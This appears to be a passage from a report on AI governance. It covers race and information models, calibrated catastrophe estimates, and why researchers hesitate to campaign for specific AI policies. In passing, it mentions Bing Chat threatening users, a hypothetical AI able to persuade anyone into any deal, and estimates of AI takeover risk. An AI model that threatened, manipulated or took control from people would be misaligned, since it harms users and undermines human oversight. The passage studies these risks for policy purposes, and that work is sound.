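| 50% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 3% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |

In this example, at least one weak standard backfires whenever t is below 100%, but the damage shrinks as the developer bears more of the specialist's costs. The two papers therefore describe the ends of a range. Nobody has measured where actual contracts fall in that range, which a lawmaker would want to know.

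### Information between rivals: when the advice reverses

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency helps, because hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to restrain each other.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the models treat timing. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot react to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival racing can start racing too, and that threat can keep both firms slow.

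The advice can also reverse within the 2013 model. It depends partly on µ, the maximum capability, which determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 19% | 23% |

When capabilities are private, a serious risk arises only if both teams are weak. As µ grows, the chance of this falls faster than the chance of a close race. When µ is large, doubling it cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public. Openness is therefore safer in the first row and secrecy in the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the role of luck also matters.

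A law that made developers publish their models' test scores could therefore help or hurt. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about timing seems closer to the AI industry, because developers release models repeatedly and can respond to one another, and this is a reason to lean towards openness. Their extension with hidden capabilities also assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. If a model can cause harm while a company is using it only internally, outsiders have a further reason to want to know about it. But their analysis covers only two firms, and a third that ignored the others could undo their restraint.

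### Why a calibrated number is not an estimate

Some of the papers on pace report precise figures, such as a 75% chance of catastrophe if three developers race. An estimate is based on observations and has a margin of error that reflects the amount of data, whereas in calibration the researcher sets a model's unknown quantities so that it reproduces the results it should.

In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 40%. The model adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period to get a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386. Safety research during the pause reduces all later danger to 35.6% of its full-speed level, which brings H down to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018 because existing AI systems remain in use, so the total is 0.511.

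Both percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the paper sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause produces the 40%. It therefore assumes, rather than finds, that the pause nearly halves the risk. The forecasters gave the 40% figure for a government cap on risk, not for a pause of this kind. Gan, who uses the same target, acknowledges that applying it to a 12-month pause is an assumption.

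Gan also shows how much the results depend on the inputs. The next table changes one of them at a time and leaves the rest of his main scenario as it was:

| Change to the main scenario | Chance of catastrophe when developers race |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Two developers instead of three | 53% |
| A head start counts half as much | 49% |
| Safety research is a quarter less productive | 89% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% |

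Nobody can rule out any of these rows except perhaps the second. The length of the takeoff period is just as uncertain. The published forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. He says his figures describe a scenario and are "not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk".

Calibrated models are still useful for comparing rules under the same assumptions and for finding which unknowns matter most. In this case, the productivity of safety research matters a great deal. Researchers could start measuring it by tracking how much a month of work reduces a countable failure, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests. It is harder to tell whether research would reduce the risk of losing control of a much more capable system at the same rate.

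### How researchers describe their own field

In 2019, Han and colleagues wrote that they used modelling because there was not yet enough data on the race to build advanced AI. Other researchers have also acknowledged that their work is at an early stage.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that AI far beyond human abilities may arrive this century, and ask which considerations should then count for more than they do today. They deliberately don't recommend particular policies. They call their approach a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a set of arrows that gives a direction at every point. Suppose one voter wants the state to spend 10% of national income on reducing inequality and another wants 40%. Someone using this approach would ask whether advanced AI gives both voters a reason to move in the same direction, for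 example by adding ten percentage points each, without settling who is right.

Bostrom and colleagues list only directions that people would want everybody to follow. They would not recommend more attacks, for example, even if advanced AI gave each of two countries more reason to attack the other. Their list, which they do not claim is complete, has four headings: efficiency, allocation, population (which covers the creation of digital minds) and process.

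Some of these directions bear on the seven groups of proposals. Bostrom and colleagues think everyone exposed to the risk should get a share of the benefits, which supports a windfall clause or a public fund. They also want governments to be able to make global arrangements much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties, which is a problem for a treaty on pace. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, as in one of their examples, signing up to any voluntary scheme would no longer be good evidence that the signer expected to benefit.

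But the directions can conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want more effort to prevent disasters and progress soon enough to benefit people alive today. A long delay could help the first goal but hurt the second. They leave the balance to each person's values, so their paper gives no basis for choosing between a one-year delay and a four-year one. They say that concrete policies will require further work.

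Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides the research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. He estimated that his review covered at best about 70% of the work on many of the questions, partly because much of it was unpublished. The review mostly lists sources by topic, and they range from peer-reviewed articles to web forums. It is useful for finding research, but it does not grade the proposals by the strength of their evidence. A more recent review that does so may not exist yet.

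Siegmann's research agenda for economists, also from 2023, is labelled "Version 0.1" and "Preliminary". She notes that academic work on governing AI development is often missing. Her agenda describes the windfall clause in a paragraph and compute pricing in a sentence. Much of the rest is open questions, such as when society should ban some kinds of development, how governments should manage competition between developers, and how to enforce rules on states that do not believe in the danger.

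Economists have since taken up some of these questions. The 2026 papers by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study competition between developers. Their answers are more precise than those available in 2023 but still depend on their models. Siegmann's question about unwilling states remains largely open.

### Other policies that began with theory

Governments have often acted on theory before they had good evidence. Siegmann's example is climate policy. Economists used models that link the economy to the climate, such as William Nordhaus's DICE, to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each additional tonne of emissions. She thinks these estimates improved policy and that AI forecasts could do the same.

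She also explains that the comparison is imperfect because AI may develop faster than the climate changes and is harder to quantify and predict, and scientists will probably disagree about it much more. The difference in speed seems most important, because a government can revise a carbon tax many times as better data arrives, while a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might not be clearly tested until it fails.

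Gujarat had required private pollution audits for more than a decade, based on a reasonable but untested theory, before the experiment found that many of the reports were false and showed how to fix the system. The experiment was possible because the state already had hundreds of audited plants to study.

Connecticut could build a similar experiment into its AI pilot from the start. With at most five approved private bodies and perhaps only a few companies, the results would be imprecise, but they would come from actual AI audits.

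## Why researchers hesitate to advocate specific policies

Connecticut will build an experiment into its pilot only if someone persuades state officials to do it. Many AI policy researchers have been reluctant to do this kind of advocacy. Some doubt that they know which policies would help, and others worry that campaigning would harm their reputation, their funding or the policy itself.

### Who has said that they hold back

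Luke Muehlhauser ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American funder. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020, he explained why the funder often gave low priority to particular policy goals. He could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether speeding up AI development would raise or lower the risk. In 2021 he added that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other experienced people, and that they agreed on very little.

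In April 2023, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggested licences for frontier models, tests by independent auditors, clearer liability and a narrow antitrust exemption for safety work, among other things. But Muehlhauser warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could turn out to be harmful, and that his post "shouldn't" convince anyone. In a footnote that helps explain his caution, he wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured measures such as subsidies for American chip factories, but now weakly expected them to do more harm than good because they might bring advanced AI sooner.

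As a rule, some institutions avoid advocating specific policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) "does not make specific policy recommendations". More than 100 experts guided the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Singer and Munga (2026) presented it in a piece of the same title on the website of their employer, the Carnegie Endowment. The page carried a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy.

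Individuals who recommend policies often recommend only a few. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh supports two measures but otherwise calls near-term AI policy "confusing". Some proposals look great to him until he traces their effects through a detailed scenario of the future.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, gives the most candid account of self-censorship. He says that staff at other think tanks discuss extinction with him in private, but that almost all of these think tanks obscure the subject in public. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. About ten organisations invited CeSIA to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, because the organisations feared that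 officials who disagreed with the first risk listed would stop reading. He hesitated for two weeks, then declined and sent a separate submission.

CeSIA's head also tried to measure how rarely organisations voice concern about AI takeover. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, one contained the word "takeover". A reader who had an AI model check every submission found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or a similar concern in other words. CeSIA's head then reread the 64 that his own tool had flagged for this concern and found about nine that mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. These counts don't show how many of the other organisations were hiding their views, since many may not have been worried.

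These accounts show that some well-placed people hold back from advocating specific policies. Most of the accounts come from funders or think-tank staff, so they don't show how common this is among the economists, lawyers and computer scientists whose proposals the earlier sections describe. Some advocacy also happens out of public view. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser (lukeprog) credits progress mostly to people who worked behind the scenes for years, and considers public argument a small part of what is needed.

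### A policy could do more harm than good

Muehlhauser's main reason for caution was what he called sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the effect of reaching a goal would be positive or negative. He illustrated it with two grants of $1 million each. The first has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 = 40.

The second also has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, but it has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is

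0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each dollar achieves only half as much, so a funder with a high bar would reject it.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, replied in 2025 that this degree of doubt was out of date. He argued that the best proposals amount to making a developer get a second opinion from an insurer, auditor or regulator before it releases an expensive model. He put the cost of his group's own proposals at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. He compared that with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million per life.

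This calculation assumes that the law would reduce the risk, which is what Muehlhauser was unsure about. If the same law raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example by giving the lead to a more reckless developer, it would do $1 trillion of harm. Large stakes make it more important to know whether a law would help or harm, but they aren't evidence either way. Green-Lowe has a stronger argument when he asks sceptics to name a specific way in which a rule would backfire. They can do so for some rules, since the models of weak standards and of information between rivals imply opposite policies under different assumptions. It is harder to think of a way in which a requirement to report serious accidents confidentially to a regulator would backfire.

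Staying vague has dangers too. According to a summary by CeSIA's head, Richard Ngo thinks that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal can make people race harder or found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. If he is right, a researcher who warns about AI but recommends nothing may take a greater risk than one who recommends a modest rule.

### Early laws may be hard to undo

Dean Ball, whose proposal for private governance became the basis of several bills, takes the possibility of superintelligence fairly seriously. But according to CeSIA's head, Ball thinks that a bias towards action leads to bad laws that stay in place, and that the American government is so incompetent and self-serving that light regulation is safer. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait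 for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Muehlhauser's second grant can show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose it is a law instead, with the same chances of helping and harming. If the government can repeal a harmful law quickly, the harm falls from 100 to 25. If it waits for evidence, it avoids the harmful law altogether but loses a quarter of the benefit of a good one. (The figures for repeal and waiting are invented.)

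| What the government does | Result if the law helps (40%) | Result if it harms (20%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes it with no way back | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Passes it and can always repeal it | 100 | −25 | 35 |
| Passes it and manages to repeal it half the time | 100 | −62.5 on average | 27.5 |
| Waits for evidence | 75 | 0 | 30 |

Acting now is better than waiting if repeal is certain, and worse if repeal works only half the time. Someone with Ball's view of government would think repeal unlikely. CeSIA's head thinks the chance of AI taking over may be about 50%, so for him the loss from waiting is far more than a quarter. He says the disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is.

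Drafters can write a law so that its mistakes are more likely to be corrected. Green-Lowe's model bill set up an office whose only job was to follow the technology and revise the bill's technical thresholds. An expiry date would also help, because a bad law would lapse unless legislators voted to keep it. But a good law could lapse the same way, and companies might postpone expensive safety work in the hope that it would.

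Green-Lowe also doubts that waiting will make drafting easier. If AI is developing faster every year, a bill written in three years may become outdated even faster than one written now. This is a good argument against waiting for the technology to settle down, but not against waiting for a particular piece of evidence, such as the results of the first AI audits.

### How much evidence to demand

Some opponents of regulation say they would support it if there were better evidence of harm. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting policies that involve heavy commitments.

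Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring solid evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from ever appearing, partly because companies decide what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also find it easier to study a model's openly prejudiced statements than its subtler biases, so a government that acts only on solid findings will tend to neglect the subtler ones. Past success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

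Casper and colleagues also think industry influences the evidence. Most computer science professors in one study they cite had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research before anyone regulated them. Five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that their article did not disclose.

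Those ties were worth disclosing, but neither they nor the tobacco industry's past use of a similar argument shows that the argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. Their case is stronger when it rests on the difference between rules that restrict what developers may build and rules that make them reveal what they know, because disclosure rules produce the evidence needed for restrictions. They list 15 goals for producing such evidence and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more to meet them.

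The two groups disagree less than their argument suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted evaluations, incident reports and monitoring, but did not say what part regulators should play. The remaining dispute is largely over whether the law should compel companies to provide them. Compulsory disclosure could answer some of the previous section's open questions about incentive-based policies, such as how developers and specialists write their contracts.

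Bommasani and Stephen Casper were both in the group that wrote the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and its reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The need to satisfy all of them may be part of why the report describes the dilemma but does not resolve it, since such a group can agree on a summary of findings much more easily than on whether to endorse a bill.

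### Dangerous ideas and lone campaigners

Some researchers have kept their discussions of AI strategy private because they feared spreading dangerous information. That concern is reasonable for a paper on how to cheat in a safety test, but much less so for the proposals in the earlier sections, since a draft liability statute doesn't help anyone build or misuse an AI system.

A second fear is that one overconfident person will act on behalf of everyone. Suppose ten researchers each consider a proposal that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it good. If any one of them can start a campaign, the chance that somebody does is

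1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

When more people are able to act alone, the one who acts is more likely to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

The same calculation also shows a risk in staying silent. If the proposal is good, each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and any of them can talk the others out of it, the group will drop it 65% of the time. A vote works much better than either rule. If the researchers campaign only when at least half of them are in favour, the harmful proposal gets through about once in 600 times. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which may not be true of people who read the same papers and apply to the same funders. Still, it is a reason to consult colleagues before campaigning, but not a reason never to campaign.

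### Making AI safety a party issue

Funders have been wary of advocacy partly because if one party adopts a cause, the other may reject it. A policy that might have passed with votes from both sides could then fail for years. CeSIA's head answers that AI policy is already partisan.

But by his own figures, 39 members of the US Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill together that would make developers test frontier models for signs of losing control before release. The subject still seems to have support in both parties, which a clumsy campaign could seriously damage. But researchers' silence would not necessarily preserve that support, since companies and politicians with less interest in balance would still be talking about the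 subject.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Researchers often say that officials listen to them because they seem neutral. CeSIA's head thinks international institutions invite his organisation to technical meetings partly because it looks serious, and that a pure campaign group would have limited influence with them.

Muehlhauser's 2023 list shows how quickly a recommendation can attract this kind of trouble. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted it for the blog's large readership of economists. The response there to Muehlhauser's proposal for security features on advanced chips was that it looked like a plan for a surveillance society and would hurt the reputation of effective altruism, a movement many people in AI safety belong to.

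In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues randomly assigned 1,235 American adults to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest only reported a finding, while others called for action in general or for a particular policy. Readers rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated him less credible when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the six statements.

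In the experiment, advocating a policy did not in itself measurably damage the scientist's standing, but advocating nuclear power did. A researcher who recommends AI audits may be in the same position as the scientist who recommended carbon limits, and one who wants a five-year pause may be closer to the one who recommended nuclear power. The experiment doesn't show whether either comparison holds. It also measured only how ordinary readers reacted to a single statement, with no opponent attacking the scientist afterwards. A minister's adviser who hears from both sides every week might react differently.

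Endorsing a candidate seems to be riskier than recommending a policy. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In a large experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told a random half of the participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters barely changed their opinion. The endorsement did little to change what either group thought of the candidates.

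Together these results suggest that academics can usually recommend a specific rule for AI without losing much trust, as long as they don't also support a party. Confirming this for AI would require repeating Kotcher's experiment with a computer scientist in place of the climate scientist. That would be cheap, since it needs only a short text and an online survey.

### Charity law, funders and careers

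Most American think tanks are charities, which can spend only a limited amount on lobbying. A charity that opts for a fixed limit may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual budget on lobbying and a shrinking share of the rest, up to $1 million in total. One with a $2 million budget could spend $250,000. Research doesn't count towards the limit merely because it favours one position, provided it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion. A researcher may write that one kind of liability rule would prevent more harm than another without bringing the charity near its limit. Green-Lowe therefore thinks many charities are far more timid than the law requires.

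Funders may restrict advocacy more than the law does. CeSIA's head explains that research is safer to fund because a failed paper only wastes money, while a failed campaign can make things worse. This is the sign uncertainty Muehlhauser describes, applied to choosing between grants. Green-Lowe's organisation could not get funding from most of the large AI safety donors and expected its ten staff to have to look for other work. He attributes this to a prejudice against advocacy, though the donors may have had other reasons.

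Universities reward publications, so a professor who spends six months on a bill has little to show a promotion committee, especially if the bill fails. In the terms of the first section, campaigning fails the professor's participation constraint, even if everyone else would gain from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI in 2023 between senior European Commission officials and outsiders: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The officials chose whom to meet, so the figures reflect their preferences as well as the academics' reluctance.

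### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance has the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He sorted people by job title, using some LinkedIn profiles and the websites of organisations he knew. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did.

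He calls the count approximate and has not published the list of names. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, and adding them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and adding them as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Many researchers also spend some time with officials. He estimates that if they spent a tenth of their time this way, and that time were half as effective as a full-time advocate's, the ratio would fall to a little under three.

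He left most professors out of the count because he assumed they were busy with teaching and pure scholarship. The count is therefore evidence about think tanks, and it provides little evidence about the academics who designed most of the proposals in the earlier sections.

A ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate also doesn't show by itself that there are too few advocates. Suppose influence is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates, because advocates need proposals and proposals need advocates. Dividing the same 258 people equally would then increase influence by 48%. Green-Lowe believes that enough good proposals already exist and new ones hardly matter. If so, having mostly advocates would be better still. But if most existing proposals are untested or harmful, more advocates would only spread them faster.

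Readers of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* raised this objection. Its author wants at least one advocate for every researcher, arguing that companies are not even applying the safety measures everyone knows about. One reader doubted that those measures would be enough. Another worried that campaigning for today's safety tests might do harm if future AI systems keep learning after release and make those tests obsolete. The author replied that people would find out that the known measures aren't enough by applying them. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy.

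He has tried to quantify what political support could achieve, using estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is and 7% under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one person's judgments, but both versions imply that an agreement among governments would greatly reduce the risk. They don't show how much one more advocate would help governments reach one.

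### Eleven orphaned policies

Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies, meaning ideas that researchers had proposed but that nobody had worked out in enough detail for a legislator or company to adopt. Five of them concern incentives that earlier sections discussed:

| Policy | What already existed in 2025 | What he found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A schedule of rates | Wording for a company's charter or bylaws |
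| Antitrust waiver for talks on safety standards | A proposal from 2021 | A draft letter for the Justice Department to sign |
| Strict liability | Weil's legal analysis | A bill for each state and test cases for judges |
| Compulsory insurance | Papers on its benefits | The minimum cover, the deductible and the exclusions |
| Public money for safety research | A $20 million allocation in 2023 | An estimate of how much researchers could usefully spend |

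The others include an international crisis hotline, the monitoring of large computing clusters and limits on autonomous weapons.

He advises researchers to write the bill themselves, because drafting it exposes problems they can overlook in a paper. When his group drafted one, everyone asked which government department would run the new office. The group had to talk to officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and learned that the institute did not regulate companies and did not want to.

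In some of these cases, though, the missing detail is a research problem. Nobody can specify the minimum insurance cover until someone has worked out how much would change a developer's behaviour and how much insurers could supply. In the earlier example, changing behaviour required far more cover than insurers could supply, so an advocate with a well-drafted bill would still face a hard choice. The antitrust waiver comes closer to lacking only an advocate. The letter would be short, and the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hold the kind of meetings it would cover.

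### Researchers who campaigned

Academics have sometimes turned an idea into law. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Ash Carter and others at Harvard studied what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to help their staff draft a bill. Nunn recalled that building a consensus among senators took three to four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser told this story at the start of the article in which he explained why he was unsure about AI policies. The cases differ because hardly anyone in 1991 thought securing loose warheads might make the world more dangerous.

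Several people whose proposals appear in earlier sections have also done more than publish. Gillian Hadfield's and Ball's ideas for private regulators have reached American legislatures, and Gabriel Weil joined the board of Green-Lowe's organisation. All three worked on rules for liability or private regulation, which a single state can adopt without waiting for a treaty. That may have made it easier for them to know what to ask for.

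In 2026 more people began to ask for specific policies. In a February survey, leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. When the AI Futures Project introduced Marsh's article on confusing policies, it promised to publish its own recommendations later. It did so in July with its plan for an agreement between the United States and China, discussed earlier.

In the same month, employees of AI companies published their open letter on pacing. They are hard to dismiss as uninformed because they know the technology from the inside, but their employers could gain from a common limit. Academics with no stake in any of the companies could make the same request more credibly, which is a reason to want more of them to speak.

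Small campaigns have had some success. According to CeSIA's head, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone in Canada, persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Most papers on AI policy have achieved less than this, though other groups may have been talking to the same politicians, and a hearing is only an early step toward a law.
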